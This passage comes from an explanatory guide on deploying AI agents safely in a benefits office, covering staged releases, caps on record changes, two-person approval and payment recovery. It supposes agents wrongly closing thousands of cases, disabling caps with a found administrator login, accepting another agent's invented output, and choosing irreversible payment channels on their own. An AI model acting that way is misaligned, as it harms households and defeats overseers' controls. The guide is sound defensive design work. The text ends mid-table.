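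An office can avoid the format problem by adding the new format, running both for a while and then removing the old one. *Expand/Contract* (Hodgson, 2023) divides this into four steps. Suppose the example agency uses "yes" or "no" to record whether a case is open, and wants a new field that can hold "open", "paused" or "closed".

| Step | What the office does | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand | Adds the new field and has its programs write to both fields | Ignore the new field |
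| 2. Backfill | Fills in the new field for existing cases | Ignore the new field |
| 3. Migrate | Has programs read the new field instead of the old one | Have them read the old field again, since it is still up to date |
| 4. Contract | Stops writing to the old field and deletes it | Costly: rebuild the old field for all 400,000 cases |

Going back is easy until step 4 begins. It becomes somewhat harder once workers start pausing cases, because the old field can't store that status and someone would have to decide whether each paused case is open or closed. The office should therefore wait at least one full payment cycle before step 4, but not indefinitely. Hodgson has seen several teams struggle to finish the last step, which leaves them maintaining two formats.

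AWS engineers confirm that every server has the new version before they start writing data in a new format, a check that would have caught the server Knight missed. They also test rollback by installing the new version on half of the test machines, then on the rest, and then reversing the whole process while records keep arriving.

### Rolling back rules and agents

Rolling back an eligibility rule means redeciding every case the faulty rule decided. If each ledger entry includes the rule's version number, a program can find those cases. But the office may have no lawful rule to return to. If a new income limit took effect on July 1, for example, the old limit is no longer valid, and workers must decide cases by hand until someone corrects the new rule.

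An agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions, tools and permissions, so the office should save them together as one numbered version and record that number with each action. It should change one part at a time where it can. If it replaces the model and rewrites the instructions on the same day, it won't know which change caused a fault. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which US and other allied agencies helped write, also recommends phased deployment and a way to return to known-good behavior.

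When an agent's canary release fails, staff should first withdraw its permission to change records, which stops the damage immediately, and then restore the earlier version. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, staff should set aside those written by the faulty version, or the old version will read them. Restoring the earlier version also requires the old model, so the office should get a contractual promise that the vendor will keep it available until the rollout ends.

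If a new version limited to 1,000 cases had introduced the example agency's fault, the agent would have reached the limit at 18:50 and stopped. But a canary release limits only new versions, so agencies also need a permanent cap to stop an agent that goes wrong after months of good work.

### Two government launches

Canada's government planned to pilot its Phoenix pay system in one department before the launch. Its executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because critical functions had major defects, according to a summary published by NIK, Poland's audit office. The defects were a good reason to fix the system and then run the pilot. Instead, Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on February 24, 2016, and in the other 67 on April 21 (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018).

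The Canadian government released its Phoenix pay system in two waves and could have stopped after the first, but it had no good alternative to fall back on. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* found that testing was incomplete and that there was no adequate contingency plan for serious problems after launch. A decade later, the government is still preparing a replacement, Dayforce, and the Auditor General has warned it not to carry over the old problems, according to HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce*.

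The US Department of Education launched a new student aid form in December 2023 without a staged release. The department found 55 defects after the launch, about twice as many as in testing, according to The Public's Radio's *Watchdog sheds light on FAFSA fiasco*. As of September 2024, nine of the system's 25 contractual requirements had not been deployed, according to *Gaps in Federal Student Aid Contract Oversight and System Testing*, a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO. The department began the next year's launch with a beta test, as Douglas-Gabriel reported in *After bungling financial aid process, Ed Dept. begins testing new FAFSA*.

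### Treating similar applicants alike

During a staged release, an office treats similar people differently. If two households have the same income but only one is in the canary group, a fault in the new version could close that household's case and leave the other's open.

The U.S. Digital Service acknowledges officials' fear that phased releases will be inequitable, and says agencies can run them openly. When the State Department tested online passport renewal, for example, it limited the number of applications each day and told the public why. People who couldn't get a place could still renew by mail, but a canary release for benefit decisions may determine whether a family gets paid. The guidance doesn't address that case.

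US law allows some experiments with benefits. For example, Section 1115 of the Social Security Act lets the federal government waive certain program rules for state demonstration projects. An ordinary software release comes with no such waiver. US AI policy exempts some pilots from its safeguards, but that exemption doesn't let an office apply different eligibility rules to different people.

A staged release is easier to defend if both versions apply the same rule and the office promptly corrects any errors. The office generally can't try a change to the rule itself on a small group first. If a new income limit takes effect on July 1, the office can't leave 399,000 households on the old limit while it tries the new one on 1,000. It should run the new limit alongside the old one in June, without letting the new one affect any decisions, and switch every household on July 1.

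For other changes, random selection gives every household the same chance of going first and makes the canary group resemble the caseload, but the chosen households haven't agreed to take the risk. Volunteers are more likely to be comfortable with computers and may have simpler cases. The U.S. Digital Service suggests recruiting through nonprofits that work with underserved people, which would broaden the group without making it representative. Parallel running puts nobody's benefits at risk, but it can't show whether people understand a new letter.

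Some systems are easier to release place by place. Veterans Affairs is introducing its new health record to one group of hospitals at a time, and in April 2026 it resumed the rollout at four Michigan sites after a two-year pause, according to GovCIO Media's *First Phase of VA EHR Rollout Successful, Deputy Secretary Says*. A benefits office that released changes this way would need to choose places with different kinds of households, or it would repeat the mistake of testing a farm workers' rule in a city.

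The office can make a random canary fairer by running the old version alongside the new one. If the new version's decision is at least as good for the household, it takes effect. If the new version would pay less than the old one, or close a case the old one would keep open, a worker checks the decision first. This protects households from wrongful cuts but lets overpayments through. The office should decide before the trial whether it will ask families to repay overpayments, and tell those families if it will.

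## Limiting how many records one operation can change

An agent that has passed its canary release can still start making errors later, for example if employers adopt a pay stub format it misreads, and by then it can affect the whole caseload. In engineering, the blast radius of a faulty operation is the number of people, records or dollars it can affect. Permanent limits keep the blast radius small even when nobody suspects a fault.

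### An allowance that refills

A common way to limit speed is the token bucket, which AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes for the company's rented servers. Each customer account has a bucket of tokens, and each request uses one. The bucket refills at a fixed rate until it is full. If it holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* an hour, and it held *b* tokens *t* hours ago, then it now holds

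*tokens* = min(*B*, *b* + *r* × *t*)

as long as nobody has used any since. Over *t* hours, a customer who starts with a full bucket can make *B* + *r* × *t* requests.

One request can affect a single server or hundreds, so for some commands AWS adds a second token bucket that counts servers. A customer can shut down 1,000 servers at once, in one request or several, and then 20 a second. A benefits office should likewise deduct one token from its agent's bucket for each case the agent changes.

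Suppose the example agency gives its agent a bucket of 400 tokens that refills at 400 an hour. If the bucket is full at 18:00, the agent can close 6,400 cases by 09:00. A simple counter that allows 400 closures in each clock hour would permit 6,000 over the same period, but a fast agent could close 800 cases within minutes, 400 just before 19:00 and 400 just after.

### Caps on one command and on one day

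A rate limit slows a faulty agent but doesn't stop it, so the office also needs caps on totals. Microsoft Entra Connect, which copies an organization's user accounts to Microsoft's cloud, has such a cap. By default, if one round of copying would delete more than 500 accounts or other entries, the tool deletes none of them and emails a warning. An administrator can then list the pending deletions and decide whether to allow them.

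A cap like this would stop a single command from closing 18,000 cases, but not the example agency's agent, which closed them one at a time. To prevent that, the office needs a daily cap that all its agents share. With a daily cap of 500, the agent would have stopped by 18:25.

| Limit | Cases closed by 09:00 | Missing from the noon payment file | Workers needed to reopen them by 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
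| None | 18,000 | $5.4 million | 750 |
| 400 in each clock hour | 6,000 | $1.8 million | 250 |
| 500 a day, shared by all agents | 500 | $150,000 | 21 |

The last row assumes that the whole night counts as one day. If the count reset at midnight, the agent could close 500 cases before midnight and 500 after. Counting over the previous 24 hours avoids this. Reaching the cap should also pause the agent until a person has looked at its work, or it will make another 500 mistakes as soon as the cap allows.

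### Choosing the number

The office can base the cap on its normal daily volume. Suppose its agents check 10,000 cases on an ordinary day and close about 300, and on 99 days out of 100 they close no more than 420. Adding a 20 percent margin gives a cap of 504, or roughly 500. Known peaks, such as the month-end closure of overdue cases, need a separate allowance, because including them would raise the cap for every other day.

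The office then has to check that it could repair that many mistakes in time. At five minutes a case, one worker can reopen 24 cases between 09:00 and 11:00, so 21 workers could handle 504. If only ten were free, they could reopen 240, fewer than the agents close on a normal day. In that case, the office could let the agents close cases only during working hours, when staff would notice a fault sooner.

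Each kind of change needs its own cap. If one cap of 500 a day covered everything, an annual benefit increase for 400,000 households would take 800 days. The office therefore needs a narrow, temporary allowance for lawful mass updates. It might let one program raise benefits by 2 to 4 percent, once per household, on the night of September 30, but not close cases or cut benefits. At 50,000 cases an hour, the update would take eight hours.

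### A floor under the caseload

After an outage on February 28, 2017, Amazon changed its tool for taking servers out of service so that it removes them more slowly and refuses any removal that would leave a part of the service below its minimum capacity, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The outage began when an engineer investigating a slow billing system entered a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, and the command removed many more, including servers that two other parts of the storage service needed. Both parts had to restart completely, and the service took more than four hours to return to normal.

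Automated systems can make the same kind of mistake. During an outage in October 2025, faulty health checks led Amazon's software to take working equipment out of service. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, AWS promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a system that spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

A benefits office can set a floor for its active caseload and require approval to go below it. A floor of 398,000 would have stopped the example agency's agent at 19:40, after 2,000 closures. The daily cap would have stopped it earlier, but a floor also catches slower faults. An agent that wrongly closed 150 cases a day on top of the usual 300 would stay under the cap, but if new cases normally balance closures, the caseload would reach the floor on the fourteenth day.

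A floor also covers closures that the agent causes indirectly. For example, an agent might fail to log returned review forms, and a month-end script would then close those families' cases. Small programs need their own floors, because a program with 900 households could lose all of them while the total fell only from 400,000 to 399,100. Caseloads can shrink for good reasons, so someone should review the floors every month.

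### Stopping when results change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend comparing an agent's behavior with a baseline and pausing the agent when the behavior is unusual. In the example agency, the agents normally close 3 percent of the cases they check, or about 30 in every 1,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5.4 closures. The office could pause an agent at its 47th closure in a block of 1,000 cases, the first count more than three standard deviations above normal.

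If a misread rule made the agent close 30 percent of cases, it would reach the stopping point after about 160 cases, which takes less than three minutes at 20 closures a minute. If the cases are independent, chance alone would cause a false stop about once every 50 working days. The office should also investigate any block with fewer than 14 closures, because the agent may have started approving everyone.

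A British case shows which signals can be useful. In 2024, the tax agency HMRC ran a pilot that used travel records to find people still receiving Child Benefit after moving abroad. It began a much larger rollout in August 2025 and had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by the end of October, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Staff made each decision, so this was not an automated failure. But HMRC had dropped an early check of payroll records that removed 12 percent of matches in the pilot. By July 27, 2026, it had closed about 23,700 of the cases and found about 14,400 of those claimants eligible, its chief executive told Parliament (Marks, 2026).

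| Week starting (2025) | New enquiries | Calls handled per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | 268 | 8 |
| September 15 | 1,438 | 4 |
| September 22 | 2,520 | 8 |
| September 29 | 3,607 | 13 |
| October 6 | 4,024 | 12 |
| October 13 | 4,599 | 13 |
| October 20 | 5,240 | 13 |
| October 27 | 743 | 16 |

In the first seven weeks, HMRC never opened more than 431 enquiries in a week or handled more than 10 calls per 100 active enquiries. If it had stopped when calls first exceeded 10 per 100, it would have paused after the week of September 29, with about 9,600 enquiries open or completed. Instead, it opened about 14,600 more. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and managers might have overridden it. A cap of 450 new enquiries a week would have been reached two weeks earlier, but the September increase was planned, so the cap would mainly have forced someone to approve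 it. Requiring approval would still have been useful, because HMRC's internal auditors found that staff had made key decisions without enough scrutiny.

Other signals gave no warning. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise, probably because this group was a tiny part of nearly seven million families. The travel data had also changed to cover absences over the past five years instead of the past 12 months, but HMRC didn't notice at first because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same. An automatic stop that only counts cases would miss a fault that changes who is affected but not how many.

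When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it checked payroll records first and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. It also capped new enquiries at 50 a week and raised the cap to 100 in late April. Marks reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible, compared with 39 percent in the first rollout.

### Previewing the affected records

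A preview shows what a command would change before it runs. The Government of Canada recommends previews where a full undo is impossible, but they are also useful when an undo would be slow. On January 9, 2021, a coding error wrongly deleted the records of 112,697 people from the UK's Police National Computer. The faulty program had run in November and scheduled the deletions for January, so staff could have checked the list in the weeks between. The *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (Hogan-Howe, McKinnon and Paton, 2021) found that the team responsible might not have noticed the error even after the deletion if the fingerprint and DNA database teams hadn't intervened.

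The reviewers told the Home Office to investigate automatically suspending processes based on limits such as the number of deletions. The department accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations. The reviewers expected the restoration to take 15 weeks, and a Home Office official later told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that it had finished by the end of May (*Oral evidence*, 2021).

A badly designed preview is easy to ignore. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode most of them without reading them all, as the system allowed. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest,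 about 15 minutes after entering the order. The regulator fined the firm £33.9 million for failures in its trading controls over four years.

A preview should therefore start with the total and compare it with a normal day. For the example agency, it would have shown "18,000 closures, 60 times the daily average, $5.4 million a month", followed by the reasons and a random sample of cases. But an agent that closes cases one at a time would produce 18,000 separate previews, so the office should make it submit closures in batches. The software should then change only the cases on the approved list.

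### How caps fail

**Splitting the work.** AWS sets its limits per account and region, so a customer with several accounts has several allowances. If ten agents each had their own cap of 500, they could close 5,000 cases a day between them. Damage can also build up over time, because Microsoft's cap counts each round of copying separately and a fault that deleted 400 accounts a round would never trigger it. An office should count changes in the database itself, over a full day and across all logins. The database must check and update the count in the same step as the change. Otherwise, ten agents could each read that 499 closures had happened and close one more.

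**A cap can be too high to prevent a large error.** Citigroup had a limit of $2 billion for each stock in an order, more than 30 times the value of everything the trader meant to sell. It later cut this to $250 million. The London desk had no firm limit on an order's total value, although its New York counterpart did. The example agency's hourly limit has a similar weakness, since 6,000 closures is 20 days' normal work. An office can test a cap by replaying an ordinary day on a copy of its system, adding a fault and counting how many cases the agent closes before the cap stops it.

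An administrator can turn off Microsoft's protection with one command, and so could an agent that found the administrator's login. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that agents should be unable to change their own privileges or override their constraints. Changing the cap, the counter or the stop switch should require a login the agent can't use. The alarm should run on a separate system. For the first two hours of the 2017 outage, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public status page because the tool for editing the page depended on the storage that had failed.

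After a flood, an office may need to issue aid to 50,000 households in a day. If staff have to switch off the caps, they may forget to switch them back on. Microsoft advises customers who often delete many accounts to raise the deletion threshold rather than disable it. An office could prepare a higher emergency cap in advance. It would apply only to new payments, need two people's approval and expire after a day. The cap on closures would stay in force.

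If the cap of 500 a day also applied to reopening cases, correcting 18,000 wrong closures would take 36 days. The office should therefore let a repair program exceed the cap, but only for cases on a checked list of wrong closures.

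## Requiring two people for dangerous changes

Some actions, such as destroying an encryption key, deleting a backup or raising a cap, are too dangerous to leave to one person. For these, an office can use dual authorization, a technical rule that lets an action run only after two authorized people approve it. A worker who requests the action counts as one of the two, but an AI agent that requests it does not.

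### From the request to the log

Suppose an administrator at the example agency wants to delete backup 0412, whose retention lock has expired.

1. The administrator submits the exact command and a reason. The software stores the command without running it.
2. A second person logs in with a separate credential and sees the command and what it would delete. The software refuses approvals from the administrator's own accounts and from any agent's.
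3. If the second person approves, the software ties the approval to a fingerprint of the command, which is a code computed from its text. Changing 0412 to 0421 would produce a different fingerprint, and the approval would no longer match.
4. The approval works once and expires after 30 minutes.
5. The software runs the command under an account that neither person can use directly. It records the command, both names, the times and the result in a log that neither of them can edit.

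The fingerprint protects only what the command states explicitly. "Delete all expired backups" might cover three backups when the second person approves it and forty a week later, so the software should turn such a command into a fixed list before approval. Setting an expiry time prevents old approvals from being used. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

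The second person should see the command itself as well as the agent's description of it, because an agent that has misread an income rule will describe the resulting case closures as correct. The two-person requirement also has to cover every way of making the change. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions once covered only those made through its dashboard, and a two-person requirement that applied to only one screen would leave the same gap.

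### Separate duties and unchecked signatures

Separation of duties divides a process among several people so that nobody controls all of it. For example, the worker who approves a household's application might not be allowed to enter its bank details. But each worker still acts alone on one step, so the worker who enters bank details could change thousands of them without anyone else's agreement. Dual authorization addresses this by requiring two people to agree to the same step.

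A manager's signature on a form or a help-desk ticket gives less protection if the software never checks it, because the administrator who carries out the request can do more than the manager approved, by mistake or on purpose.

### Five federal controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is the US government's catalogue of security controls. Five of its optional additions, called enhancements, require dual authorization. Its companion, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B), lists the controls federal systems need by default at low, moderate and high impact.

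| Control | What needs two people | Default baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Privileged commands and other actions the agency chooses | None |
| CM-5(4) | Changes to system components and system-level information the agency chooses | None |
| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting audit records | None |
| MP-6(7) | Wiping storage media | None |
| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying backups | None |

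A federal system can therefore meet even the high baseline without requiring two people for any action, including destroying its backups. The moderate and high baselines do include separation of duties (AC-5), but NIST suggests that a small organization might use stronger screening or more frequent audits instead.

Agencies can add controls that the baselines leave out. The example agency should start with CP-9(7) and AU-9(5), because without backups and logs it could neither repair a mistake nor find out what happened. AC-3(2) is the most flexible, since the agency writes its own list of actions, which could include raising a cap or giving an agent more access. CM-5(4) could cover changes to an agent's instructions if the agency includes those instructions in its list of system information.

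### Certifying and disbursing officers

The US government has long required two officials for payments. Under 31 U.S.C. 3325, a disbursing official may pay money only on a voucher certified by the agency's head or an authorized certifying officer. The disbursing official checks that the voucher is in proper form and correctly computed from the certified facts, but doesn't investigate those facts again.

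Under 31 U.S.C. 3528, an officer who certifies an illegal, improper or incorrect payment may have to repay it personally. The head of GAO can grant relief, for example if the officer relied on official records and couldn't reasonably have discovered the error.

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service disburses most federal payments, nearly 1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) describes how agencies submit payments through the bureau's Secure Payment System. A data entry operator creates a schedule of one or more payments, and a separate certifying officer examines and approves it. The software then sends the schedule for disbursement.

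An AI agent could take over the data entry, but the certifying officer would still be liable and might have to repay a bad payment. That gives the officer a strong reason to check the agent's work, provided that the schedule of payments is short enough to check.

### Write access to a Treasury payment system

In January 2025, two members of the Treasury's team for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a presidential initiative to modernize federal software, began work on payment systems at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The bureau planned to give one of them read-only access, according to *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025), a sworn statement by one of its deputy commissioners. Instead, an administrator gave that employee's account permission to change data in the Secure Payment System.

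GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) traces the mistake to a confusing request. The person who wrote it had switched several times between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last entry before approval was "read/write". Nobody then had to check that the access granted matched the access approved. While the error lasted, the account could have changed the amounts of federal payments.

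Accounts of the dates conflict. Gioeli told the court on February 11 that the employee had write access during a supervised session on February 5, and that staff discovered the error the next morning. Later reviews by GAO and the Treasury Office of Inspector General dated the error to January 31 and its correction to February 1, before the employee first logged in to that system. The earlier dates are probably right, because GAO took them from the account's logs, while the bureau was still examining its logs when Gioeli made the statement. Neither Gioeli nor the two reviews found that the employee had changed any payment data.

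Dual authorization would have prevented the mistake only if the second person had seen a clear request. If software applied the approved access level automatically, the administrator could not misread it, but the software would still have applied "read/write" if the ticket listed it. The request should have one field for the access level, and any change to that field should cancel earlier approvals. An office should handle requests for an agent's access the same way.

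The other team member had no account and instead watched bureau staff open the systems. GAO found that no logs linked this "over the shoulder" access to the person watching, so the bureau couldn't list every system that person had seen. When a worker runs a command at someone else's request, the approval log should name both people.

### Can a second agent be the second person?

If the example agency's agents close 300 cases a day and a worker needs five minutes to check each one, having one person check each case takes 25 hours of work a day. A second agent could check them all in minutes, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

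Let *s* be the share of the first agent's errors that the second agent is bound to repeat, and *d* the share of the remaining errors that it catches. The share that gets past both agents is

*missed* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)

The table applies this to the 18,000 wrong closures, assuming that the second agent catches 90 percent of the errors it doesn't share.

| Errors the agents share | Wrong closures that get through |
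|---|---|
| None | 1,800 |
| Half | 9,900 |
| All | 18,000 |

Two copies of one model with the same instructions would probably be close to the last row, because the original fault was a misread rule. A different model that sees the pay stubs but not the first agent's conclusion should do better, although both models could misread an ambiguous rule. If the office can write the rule as ordinary code, a program that recalculates the income is a more independent check than another agent.

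Agents can also trust each other too much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents accepting another agent's invented output as true, and warn that one compromised agent can exploit the way a group of agents reaches agreement.

Their guidance, published in May 2026, still gives agents a role in approvals. It recommends approval by multiple agents for actions with moderate stakes, and both human approval and agreement among the agents for actions with high stakes. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

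This is a sensible division, but the guidance doesn't say where moderate stakes end. The example agency could use its inventory to decide, letting a second agent approve actions that the agency can easily compensate for and requiring a person to approve anything harder to reverse or more harmful, such as closing a case. Approval by one person and several agents still isn't dual authorization, so the agency should keep a two-person rule for the few actions that could destroy its means of recovery.

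### When approvers stop reading

People who see too many requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Citigroup's trader, for example, overrode most of 711 warnings. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs, the gate would have produced about 66 routine requests for each harmful action it stopped. Attacks were far more common in those runs than an office should expect.

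Approvers can miss even obvious errors in federal payments. At the request of the Treasury Office of Inspector General, the Fiscal Service searched two months of payments for impossible taxpayer numbers, such as 999-99-9999, and found more than 560,000 payments with them, worth about $23 billion. Certifying officers had approved the schedules containing these payments. Many of the payments may still have been correct, since a bad number doesn't prove that the wrong person was paid. The auditors also found that bureau staff had validated incomplete forms for delegating payment authority.

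These figures suggest that software should reject impossible values before a person sees the request. Approvers could then spend their time on questions that need judgment, such as whether a household's income has changed. The figures don't measure fatigue itself, because they can't show whether the approvers were tired, rushed or never told to look.

Requiring dual authorization less often also helps. If two people each spent five minutes on every one of the 300 daily closures, the work would take 50 hours a day. If the office reserved dual authorization for about a dozen requests a week, two people could each spend 15 minutes on every request, for a total of six hours a week. One worker could approve ordinary closures in batches after previewing each one. The worker would miss some individual errors but would probably notice a batch 60 times the usual size.

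The AC-3(2) entry reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. Rotation also gives approvers a break and makes it harder for two colleagues to fall into the habit of approving each other's requests. The software could choose the second person at random from a pool of trained people, so that the requester can't pick a friend. Everyone in the pool should understand the commands, because someone who doesn't would have to trust the requester.

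An office can test whether its approvers are reading the requests by occasionally planting a faulty one that the software will never run. If approvers accept 5 of 20 planted requests, the office should give them fewer requests to review or improve the approval screen before it relies on their approval.

### Emergency access

A two-person rule can delay an urgent repair if nobody else is available. NIST's entry for AC-3(2) tells agencies to weigh this risk where they need an immediate response. The simplest precaution is to let any worker on duty pause an agent or withdraw its permissions alone, but require two people to restart the agent or restore those permissions. At the example agency, the first worker to notice the closures at 09:00 could then have stopped them at once.

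Some repairs need more power than that. NIST describes emergency accounts, which an agency creates in a crisis and which may bypass the normal approval process. In the moderate and high baselines, control AC-2(2) requires the system to disable or remove them automatically after a set time. NIST distinguishes these from "accounts of last resort", which remain available permanently, so an office should guard their credentials more closely. Control AC-3(10) covers audited overrides of access rules, but no baseline includes it.

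The example agency could set its emergency accounts to expire after four hours and alert several managers whenever someone opens one. No AI agent should be able to open one or read its password. Even these accounts should not be able to delete locked backups or logs, since no repair requires that.

On the next working day after staff use an emergency account, someone who didn't use it should check whether the emergency justified each command, and revoke any permission that staff no longer need. If staff open emergency accounts every month, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow.

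### Removing access when staff leave

All three baselines include PS-4, which requires an agency to disable a departing employee's access within a period the agency sets. Only the high baseline adds PS-4(2), which automates part of the process. The Treasury and its Fiscal Service set the period at two business days. In the 2025 episode, the bureau removed the employee's access on the day of the resignation, but GAO found that neither the bureau nor the Treasury held the required exit interview.

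Two days is far too long to wait before cutting off the access of someone who can delete a database. The twin brothers deleted 96 government databases on the day their employer fired them, so an employer should cut off such access before the dismissal meeting. A two-person rule wouldn't have helped if each brother could have approved the other's commands.

Besides disabling the person's own login, the office should cancel any approvals that person gave for commands that haven't run yet, replace shared passwords and access tokens the person could have copied, and assign a new owner to any agent the person managed. Until the new owner has reviewed the agent's permissions, the agent should be able to read records but not change them.

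## Recovering money after a payment has been sent

Two people can approve a payment file and still miss a mistake in it. If staff find the mistake after the payment, their chance of recovering the money depends mainly on how the agency sent it and how long ago. Payment finality is the point after which nobody can withdraw a payment without the recipient's consent or a separate legal process. A wire reaches that point within seconds. An agency can reverse a batch bank transfer for about a week, but only for a few kinds of error.

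### From the certified file to the bank account

Most federal benefit payments go through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network that carries batches of transfers between US banks. The agency has less power to stop a payment at each step.

1. The agency builds the file. Until a certifying officer approves it, the agency can correct or delete it without asking anyone.
2. The officer certifies the file, and the software passes it to the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The agency now has to ask the bureau to stop it.
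3. The bureau sends the payments to a Federal Reserve Bank, which runs the ACH network for the government. The agency may still be able to send a reversal that arrives before the money moves.
4. On the settlement date, the money moves between the banks, and the recipient's bank credits the account. The agency has five more banking days to reverse certain errors.
5. The recipient spends the money. A reversal may now find an empty account.

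The third step can last longer for the government than for a company. Companies must date a payment no more than two banking days after the network processes it, but *Federal Government Participation in the Automated Clearing House* (31 CFR part 210) exempts federal agencies from that limit. An agency that sends its file early has more time to notice a fault before the payment date.

### Reversing a bank transfer

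Nacha, the association that writes the ACH rules, allows reversals for only a few reasons. According to its *Reversals and Enforcement*, a sender can reverse a payment that was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient or had the wrong amount. The sender can also reverse a payment dated later than intended, a withdrawal dated earlier than intended, and certain wage payments to departing employees.

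The list doesn't include payments to people who turn out to be ineligible. If an agent misread an income rule and approved 1,000 households that earn too much, each payment would still go to the intended recipient in the intended amount. A reversal would therefore probably be improper, and the agency would have to collect the money as a debt.

The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settled. The sender must also try to notify the recipient by the day the reversal settles, according to The Clearing House (2021), a bank-owned payments company. A sender that reverses a whole file does not have to notify each recipient, but must act within 24 hours of discovering the error and still meet the five-day deadline, according to a comparison by Macha, a payments association.

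A reversal must match the amount of the original payment. If an agent pays a household $3,000 instead of $300, the agency can't take back only the extra $2,700. It has to reverse the full $3,000 and send a new payment of $300. If the new payment is late, the household goes without the $300 in the meantime.

Under part 210, a federal agency must also certify to the Fiscal Service that the reversal complies with the law on recovering that kind of payment. If a program's own law requires a hearing before the agency recovers a benefit, a reversal could be unlawful even on the first day.

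The recipient's account often no longer holds enough money to cover a reversal. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) explains that the recipient's bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it for insufficient funds. The sender can try again, but the five-day limit still applies, so an agency that waits until the fifth day gets only one attempt.

### Benefits paid after a death

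A separate process called reclamation covers federal benefits paid after someone has died or become legally incapacitated. The agency must start it within 120 days of when it learned, or should have learned, of the death, and can normally reclaim payments going back six years. The government claims the money from the bank, which owes the full amount if it knew about the death and less if it didn't.

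Suppose a recipient dies on March 10, and the bank, unaware of the death, receives $300 on the first of each month from April through July. The account holds $350 when the agency's notice arrives. The bank returns the $350, and the agency tries to collect the remaining $850 from whoever withdrew it. If the agency collects nothing, the bank also owes the payments it received within 45 days of the death, here April's $300. The government then recovers $650 of its $1,200. If the bank doesn't pay, the Federal Reserve takes the money from the bank's own account.

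An agency can't use reclamation to recover a duplicate payment to a living person. Reclamation also means that an AI agent that wrongly marked living people as dead could set off thousands of claims against their banks. If the agency decides that a claim was wrong, Part 210 requires it to return the money to the bank, but sets no fixed deadline.

### Wires, instant payments and checks

Agencies use Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire service, for large or urgent payments. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation J, a Reserve Bank has paid the receiving bank once it credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever happens first. That normally takes seconds. Afterwards, the agency can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank has to agree and has little reason to if its customer has already withdrawn the money.

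Regulation J also covers FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, which runs day and night. The recipient's bank must make the money available as soon as it accepts the payment, so an agent could send money at 03:00 on a Sunday and the recipient could spend it before any staff are awake. Agents shouldn't choose the payment channel themselves, because an agent trying to help a household whose benefit was late might pick the fastest channel, which is also the hardest to reverse.

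Treasury checks are much easier to stop. The agency asks the Treasury to cancel the check, and banks can look up a check in a Treasury system before they cash it. An uncashed check becomes void a year after its date. But the Treasury stopped issuing most paper checks after September 30, 2025, so few benefit payments can still be stopped this way.

| Channel | Window | Who decides | Likely recovery |
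|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before release | Until the Treasury sends the payment | The agency, or the Treasury at its request after certification | All of it |
| ACH reversal | Five banking days after settlement, for listed errors | The agency starts it, but the recipient's bank can return it | High at first, then falling as people spend |
| Reclamation of benefits | 120 days after the agency learns of a death | The agency, with a claim against the bank | Everything if the bank knew, otherwise often only part |
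| Fedwire | Seconds | The receiving bank, once the transfer is final | Poor if the recipient has moved the money |
| FedNow | Seconds, at any hour | The recipient's bank, once it has accepted the payment | Poor if the recipient has spent the money |
| Treasury check | Until someone cashes it, up to a year | The Treasury, at the agency's request | All of it if nobody has cashed the check |

### One file sent twice

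Suppose the example agency is a federal office and pays 4,000 of its households by bank transfer. Its agent submits their June payment file, gets no confirmation because the connection drops, and submits the file again. A certifying officer approves both submissions. The duplicate settles on Monday, June 1, so each household receives $600 instead of $300. The office has overpaid $1.2 million in total.

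If someone had spotted the second file before the Treasury released it, the office could have cancelled it at almost no cost. Software could do both without a person if each payment had a unique number, as each compensating step does in a saga. The number could combine the case, the month and the purpose.

If staff find the duplicate on Wednesday, June 3, they have until Monday, June 8, for the reversals to reach the banks. Suppose 85 percent of the accounts can cover the $300. The first attempt then recovers $1,020,000 from 3,400 households, and banks return the other 600 reversals unpaid. If the office tries those again on June 8 and 150 succeed, it recovers another $45,000. It is still missing $135,000 from 450 households.

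If staff find the duplicate on June 22, they can no longer reverse it, but they can ask the banks to return the money. The table assumes that the banks return 400 of the 4,000 payments.

| When staff find the duplicate | Recovered from accounts | Still missing | Households that owe $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
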